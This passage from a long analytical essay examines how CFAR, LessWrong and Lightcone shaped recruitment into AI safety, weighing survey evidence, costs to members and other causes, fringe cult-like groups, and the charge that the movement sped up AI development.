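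Two donors, including the lawyer, said they would stop or probably stop giving. The other had already held back some money because CFAR seemed biased towards certain causes, and offered to fund a neutral institute more generously if anyone started one. A third reader liked the new direction and planned to keep donating. According to Salamon's later account, most of the money came from people worried about AI, so CFAR could probably afford to lose the other donors and had little financial incentive to listen to them.

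Defenders of the change made two main arguments. The first was that people plan better together when each knows that the others are all committed to AI safety, which they cannot know if CFAR presents itself as neutral. That is a reasonable argument for a research team but a weaker one for a school, whose pupils have not yet made up their minds. The second was a reply to a reader who worried that CFAR would attract fewer people to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many had followed the pattern "Come for the rationality, stay for the x-risk". Someone answered that this would be fine, and arguably an improvement, if those who came were better suited to AI safety. Another commenter wrote that the community's survival was now secondary to solving existential risk.

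Yudkowsky took the opposite approach in his essay. He accepted that most pupils would go to other causes, since he expected a wide effort to produce so many pupils. Whether a smaller and better-suited group is worth more depends on what AI safety lacks. Selection makes sense if the field needs a few exceptional researchers, as Yudkowsky's remark about olympiads implies, but a narrow school gives up most of the benefit if the field needs a public that can follow the argument.

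One commenter on *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* suggested that a new organisation could teach people working on AI while CFAR stayed general and kept its name, much as the funder Open Philanthropy had split off from GiveWell and left GiveWell's work as it was. Salamon doubted that there was enough money or staff to run a good general school as well. She mentioned a small spin-off under Galef, called Convergence, which would arrange double-crux conversations and take no position on AI. Her doubt about money matters for judging the 2009 plan, because many causes could have paid for a shared school if they had valued one.

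### CFAR since the pandemic

COVID-19 stopped the workshops in 2020, and CFAR went quiet for about five years. *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025) then announced trial workshops in California in November 2025 and near Austin, Texas, in January 2026. CFAR now asks people to call it "A Center for Applied Rationality", because it no longer wants to look like the only official center for the subject. All the instructors work part-time. Fees range from $2,000 to $5,000 depending on income, and about two thirds of the material is from the old curriculum. *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* (Kingsley and pregreene, June 2026) announced that the next workshop would run from 30 September to 4 October in the Bay Area.

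The new CFAR is closer to the neutral school of 2009 than CFAR was in 2016. It describes its workshops as something like a convention for rationality hobbyists from many schools of thought. Salamon now regrets having treated guests as a means to progress on AI, and believes the November workshop avoided this. But she says CFAR has no proven way to pay for itself in its new form.

Duncan Sabien, who worked at CFAR for three years until 2019, advised people not to go. He wrote that some staff had followed agendas they often kept to themselves, so that a participant's interests might come second, third or lower. He added that this did not seem to be a problem for at least 95 per cent of participants. He gave few details, and another commenter complained that nobody can answer a warning so general. He and Salamon agree that some staff wanted something from participants in addition to teaching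 them, but disagree about whether that has changed. If Sabien is right, the focus declared in 2016 was more honest than the earlier neutrality, because participants could at least take it into account.

### Should the community have a mission at all?

The taskforce idea depends on a link between community and useful work. Sarah Constantin, a mathematician and writer in the community, questioned that link in her 2017 essay "The Craft Is Not the Community". She argued that the community should meet its members' own needs, such as friendship and help with raising children, and that people with ambitious projects should run them in the outside world. Zvi Mowshowitz, who came from the New York group, replied that a community that gave up its mission would lose much of what made it worth having.

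Constantin's proposal resembles Yudkowsky's advice to buy warm feelings and useful results separately. It also has a practical advantage, because a project in the outside world can hire people who have never heard of LessWrong, and customers or other researchers will judge its work. Mowshowitz was closer to "Church vs. Taskforce", in which a shared goal holds the group together. The New York group is some evidence for Constantin, since its members became friends without a common project. Mowshowitz's worry is harder to test. People may have come to the early meetings because they hoped to do something important, and a purely social group might not attract them. The two views are easier to combine in a city with several projects, where people can work on one and have dinner with members of another.

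### LessWrong under Lightcone

By 2016 LessWrong was in decline, and readers broadly agreed that it lacked new material. A week before announcing CFAR's change of focus, Salamon urged people to revive the site as a single place for conversation, partly because she thought existential risk required people to reason together. A team led by Oliver Habryka rebuilt it. According to EA Forum's *Lightcone Infrastructure*, they launched the new version in 2017 and also built the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of how to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend. The team worked under CFAR's legal umbrella until Habryka set up a separate charity, for which he sought money through Manifund's *Lightcone Infrastructure*.

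Lightcone now also runs Lighthaven, a conference campus of about 30,000 square feet in Berkeley. In 2025 Lightcone built the website for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might overtake human abilities within a few years, and helped launch *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI.

Open Philanthropy made several grants to Lightcone. Eli Rose, who worked on some of them, thought LessWrong had greatly helped bring people and knowledge into AI safety. But Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's giving, withdrew from this area before Open Philanthropy had decided whether to continue. Lightcone has since depended mainly on private donors and on the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant programme concerned with humanity's long-term future. It needed about $2 million in donations for 2026, and Habryka expected to close Lightcone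 if it raised less than $1.4 million. By June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* had raised $1,457,155 through the donation site Every.org.

In August 2026 Lightcone Infrastructure still described its purpose more broadly than AI, as building "tech, infrastructure, and community" to help humanity through a critical century. In practice it puts AI first. When Habryka asked for money for 2026, he wrote that the best way he knew to improve the world was to help more people realise that AI will be a big deal, probably soon. Some of Lightcone's projects are not about AI, such as the website it built for *Deciding to Win*, a report on reforming the Democratic Party, but he defended that one too by its possible effect on humanity's future.

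LessWrong's writers can still publish on almost any subject, despite its operator's narrower priorities. In November 2025, 41 people paid to stay at Lighthaven and publish a blog post every day. They wrote almost 30 per cent of that month's posts on LessWrong, and readers gave those posts higher scores on average than the rest. One reader was delighted by how much broader the topics were than in September. But openness to many subjects is easier to provide than what Yudkowsky asked for in 2009, which was for many causes to help run the common effort and share the people it produced. LessWrong has one operator, whose main concern is the same as his.

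## Did it bring people into AI safety, and at what cost?

The most detailed evidence on how people came to work on AI risk is a survey that Open Philanthropy ran between September and November 2020. It invited 242 people, and 217 answered the questionnaire, which took about three hours. Its advisers had picked the invitees for their promising careers in or near longtermist work, which aims to make the distant future go well. Many worked on AI risk, and others on dangerous diseases or on building up effective altruism.

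Open Philanthropy measured influence in four ways. Respondents first described, without prompting, what had most increased the good they expected to do, and then chose up to four top factors. The analysts counted how many people mentioned each organisation, author or group, and how often each was a top factor. Respondents then rated 34 listed influences, such as books, charities and discussion sites. An item received 1 point for helping someone slightly, 3 for helping and 10 for helping a lot, and lost the same amounts for hindering. Finally, respondents named the three listed items that had helped them most. The analysts also weighted each person's answers by a rough guess at how much good that person's career would do.

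Yudkowsky's writings were among the most influential items on several of these measures, along with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, university and local effective altruism groups, and the works of the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer. CFAR and LessWrong were in a second tier, near the top on some measures and much lower on others. Respondents had to credit Yudkowsky's essays separately from LessWrong, so the combined influence of the 2009 project was probably greater than either ranking suggests. But part of CFAR's credit came from AI programmes it ran with MIRI, and that part is weak evidence of the influence of its general workshops.

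Rationalist items also divided respondents more than other items did. Rose writes in *Introduction & Takeaways* that respondents more often disliked them or said the items had done harm. Reports of harm were still rare for nearly every item. The analysts classed 10 of the 34 items as rationalist, and some of those were popular.

The survey is better at showing which influences people remember than at showing what caused their careers. Open Philanthropy itself came first or second when respondents saw its name on a list, but 13th or 15th when they had to think of influences themselves. It also funded several of the listed organisations and knew who had given each answer. Most of the effects dated from 2015 to 2018. The sample was mainly success stories, so it left out anyone the rationalists had driven away completely. Few of the published results show what people would have done otherwise.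 Someone who credits LessWrong might have read one of Bostrom's books a year later and ended up in the same job.

### Where newer recruits come from

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, ran a similar survey in 2023. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) includes some of the results. Of 329 respondents, 25 per cent listed a university group among their top four influences, 20 per cent listed 80,000 Hours, 11 per cent listed Yudkowsky's writing and 4 per cent listed LessWrong. Yudkowsky's writing, LessWrong, the rest of Lightcone's work, Scott Alexander's writing and ESPR, a summer camp that teaches rationality to teenagers, together account for at most 68 people, or 21 per cent, compared with 82 who listed a university group. The published list does not include CFAR, whose workshops had stopped in 2020.

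Bergal also collected career stories from people whose work she admired. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was 14 when he read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's novel in which Harry thinks like a scientist. It led him to LessWrong. He went to ESPR a few years later and then spent time with the effective altruism group at Cambridge, but still expected to work in finance. A call with 80,000 Hours and a year of internships changed his mind. Ryan Kidd, who directs the research fellowship MATS, read the novel and LessWrong at school, but did not expect advanced AI soon until he came across the idea again through effective altruism around 2020.

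Bergal chose these stories to support her case for more recruiting, so we can't tell from them how common such careers are. Credit is also hard to divide, because in both cases Yudkowsky's writing came years before the decision to work on AI, and it took other people to turn an interest into a job.

In surveys of effective altruists, the share of respondents who first heard about the movement through LessWrong fell from 39 per cent in 2014 to below 10 per cent in 2024. Sleegers and Moss found in *EA Survey 2022* that LessWrong had become a less common route, while 80,000 Hours, personal contacts and groups had become more common. Readers of the 2022 results asked whether the site was recruiting fewer people or other routes had grown. One pointed out that Open Philanthropy had spent at least $211 million on expanding the longtermist part of the community, so growth in other routes is a large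 part of the explanation.

AI safety has also become large enough to recruit under its own name. According to *Building the field of AI safety*, a few dozen people worked full-time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and more than a thousand did by 2025. MATS (2026) received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 programme and made about 120 offers. It has aimed more of its advertising at AI safety student groups. Bergal's impression is that many people came to the field through effective altruism before 2023, but that newcomers now more often encounter AI safety directly.

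LessWrong's share of new recruits is therefore probably still falling, even though its audience is growing. Lightcone Infrastructure counted almost twice as many users in 2025 as in earlier years, and chatbots sent some of them. The site's early influence also persists through people who now recruit others, such as Kidd. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces the whole field of AI alignment back to Yudkowsky's work, although companies and nonprofits now do more and more of the research.

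### Did the training make people think better?

Yudkowsky expected people who reasoned better to see the case for working on AI. The surveys can't distinguish this from the simpler explanation that he wrote persuasively about AI and people believed him. The essays could lead a reader to take up AI safety without improving their judgment on any other question.

In its 2015 longitudinal study, CFAR surveyed participants before a workshop and again about a year later, and they reported greater well-being on average. The study had no control group. People who pay for a long workshop may already have decided to change their lives, and some would have felt better a year later anyway. An increase in well-being also doesn't show that participants' judgement improved.

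CFAR's everyday testing had a similar weakness. According to Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), CFAR tried new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each and kept the techniques that seemed to leave workshop participants happier and better off. This is a sensible way to improve a workshop, but a technique can please people without making their beliefs more accurate.

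Better evidence comes from psychologists outside the community. In 2015 Carey Morewedge and colleagues published experiments in which people played a computer game that taught them about common biases, or watched a video about them. Two months later, the biases were still at least 23 per cent lower in those who had played the game and at least 19 per cent lower in those who had watched the video. In 2016 Welton Chang and colleagues reported on four years of forecasting tournaments in which they had randomly assigned some people to a course in probabilistic reasoning that took less than an hour. The forecasts of those who took it were 6 to 11 per cent more accurate than the control group's.

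These results make Yudkowsky's basic assumption more plausible than it was in 2009, because they show that some parts of good reasoning can be taught with brief training. But the forecasters answered questions whose answers were known within about a year. Nobody can yet check answers about the long-term effects of AI, and Salamon thought people most needed the skill for questions of that kind. The courses were also much shorter than Yudkowsky's essays, and teaching someone a little about probability does not require a community.

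Lightcone concedes that it is hard to tell whether LessWrong makes its readers saner, so it asks instead whether the site's users noticed important things early. It lists AI, cryptocurrency, the COVID-19 pandemic and the failure of many scientific studies to replicate. Noticing AI early is impressive, but Lightcone drew up the list after the fact and did not list early enthusiasms that came to nothing. A forum that attracts well-informed people could also have such a record without improving anyone's thinking.

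### What it cost the members and other causes

The harshest general assessment came from inside the community. *The Craft & The Community* (2017), a self-described post-mortem on LessWrong named after Yudkowsky's series, argued that the typical member was about as successful as they would have been without the community. The author acknowledged some exceptional individuals, but asked why the group as a whole had failed to "beat the control group".

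The essay had no control group. Its author labelled it speculation and relied mainly on observing the community's habits. Readers liked debating more than acting, volunteers preferred new projects to dull ones, and project leaders ended up doing most of the work. The author's main example of someone who had done better by leaving was Patri Friedman, whose Seasteading Institute had just agreed with French Polynesia to plan a floating settlement, though that agreement lapsed within about a year. The essay therefore does not show that members gained nothing, but it does put the burden of proof on anyone who says they gained a lot. It also repeats the 2009 objection that the community was spreading an outlook before it had results to show.

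The same essay charged that AI alignment "sucked all the air out of the room" for other causes. The author blamed groups' tendency to imitate their founders and a lack of people promoting alternatives. Meanwhile, people who wanted measurable results had moved to effective altruism. AI safety recruited successfully, but at the expense of the other causes that Yudkowsky had invited to share the work. Those causes did get something in return, because LessWrong was introducing many people to effective altruism in 2014, when the movement's most popular cause was global poverty. The exchange of supporters that Yudkowsky had hoped for did take place, though mostly through effective altruism.

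Drawing so many of its early people from one community may have harmed AI safety as well. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how the field formed through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. According to a summary in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they found that close networks and shared jargon gave the community influence but might also make its members think alike. To counter this, the 2026 paper proposes requiring researchers to publish enough of their work for outsiders to check it. Recruiting through universities should also help, if the student groups don't all teach the same reading list.

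### People who were put off

The 2010 post *Existential Risk and Public Relations* described people whom the later surveys would miss. Its author, a graduate student in mathematics, knew many clever people who might have taken existential risk seriously. Most of those who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find his claims credible, and the author thought this had made them less willing to consider the subject. One of his claims was that if a meteorite killed him, Michael Vassar would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety". The author concluded that donating to the Singularity Institute probably did more harm than good.

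One commenter supported the complaint, though they enjoyed LessWrong and had come to take these risks more seriously. Roko, a well-known contributor, had left that summer after an angry dispute over one of his posts. The commenter wrote that an outsider who had read only about that episode would reasonably suspect that LessWrong was a cult.

Carl Shulman, who knew the institute well, thought its overall effect on interest in existential risk was positive. In 2014 the post's author partly withdrew the criticism, saying it had rested on an unrepresentative picture of the institute and no longer applied to MIRI. The author added that the concerns had been legitimate but less important than they had seemed. Nobody in this exchange had counted how many people Yudkowsky attracted or repelled. The loss could still have been serious in 2010, when the field was so small that a few good mathematicians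 would have made a large difference.

### Harmful groups

Ozy Brennan, a writer in the community, interviewed ten people connected with groups on its edges for the 2025 article on rationalist cults. Brennan counted perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs. The best known are the Zizians, whom reports have linked to six violent deaths. At Leverage Research, a research organisation that developed its own theory of psychology, some teams came to believe in demons and fought each other with occult rituals, while others remained fairly normal.

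Brennan blamed part of this on what Yudkowsky's essays seemed to promise. New readers could believe that someone had worked out an art of better thinking, and that learning it would solve their problems and let them help save the world. The promise appealed especially to people in serious trouble, who were also less able to leave a bad group. The community admired people who acted on unusual conclusions, which is dangerous when the conclusions are wrong. The belief that AI might soon kill everyone could also make almost any sacrifice seem justified.

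One interviewee replied that rationalists may be no more dysfunctional than other people, and that their failures just make better stories. Brennan took this seriously, but ten interviews can't settle it. Nobody has compared the rate of abuse among rationalists with the rate in similar groups of young people. Even if the rates are similar, the community can still be responsible for the ideas that make some of its groups worse.

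Brennan's most useful finding supports the taskforce idea. Groups that learned programming, wrote papers or built something generally worked well, while those that spent their days discussing psychology and each other's motives generally did not. People working on a practical task can see when they are failing, and they have to deal with outsiders. Mike Blume was depressed and unemployed when he joined the community. He belonged to Benton House, an early shared house meant to recruit talented young rationalists. The community helped him learn useful skills and become more stable, and he now works as a programmer and donates to charities working on AI safety and global health.

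The shortage of jobs in AI safety makes the problem worse. One fellowship in the field rejects more than nine in ten applicants, so a community that tells people nothing else matters as much will leave many of them feeling useless. Brennan advised rationalists to be honest about people's chances and to stop treating lives spent on other work as pointless.

### Did it speed up AI?

The most serious charge is that warnings about advanced AI also drew people into building it. In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that he thought Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence. Altman credited him with getting many people interested in the subject, helping DeepMind get funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing a critic, but DeepMind's founders did meet Peter Thiel, an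 important early investor, through the Singularity Institute's annual conference.

A commenter on Bergal's article argued that recruiting people to work on existential risk has probably done far more harm than good, if one counts DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as results of it. Lightcone's fundraising lends support to the premise. To show that LessWrong matters, Lightcone says the site's ideas have clearly had a heavy influence on leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Such a large influence must be counted when weighing the harm as well as the good.

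The main reply in the comments was that anyone who blames the community for the companies should also credit it with making people aware of the danger. Bergal agreed. She doubted that a slower start would have gained much useful time, and thought the world would have faced the same risks with less understanding. She may be right, but this is a guess. Other companies would probably have built large language models eventually. The main question is how much later, because even a few years could have been valuable if researchers had used them well.

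Newer programmes can measure more of this. According to another comment on the article, about eight former MATS fellows work in safety for every one who works on making AI more capable. This suggests a net benefit to safety, which is the smaller field and gains more from each extra person. However, the ratio gives every job equal weight, and founding one company can have more effect than the careers of hundreds of researchers. Some of the alumni counted under safety also do work that makes AI products easier to sell.

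### Yudkowsky's later judgements

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public that calls for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. It tries to persuade readers about AI without first training them as rationalists.

Yudkowsky judged the recruiting effort harshly in his June 2022 essay "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". He wrote that he had tried very hard to replace himself because his health was poor, and had failed. His evidence was that after 21 years he still had to write such a list himself. Paul Christiano, another leading alignment researcher, replied that this was a bad test because the list was mainly a work of persuasion or teaching, which other researchers had no particular reason to prioritize.

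In his 2015 preface to the book version of the essays, Yudkowsky focused more on the teaching. He wrote that his biggest mistake was not realising that practising rationality is harder than knowing the theory. His second biggest was writing about large, abstract problems when he could have helped readers with their everyday lives.
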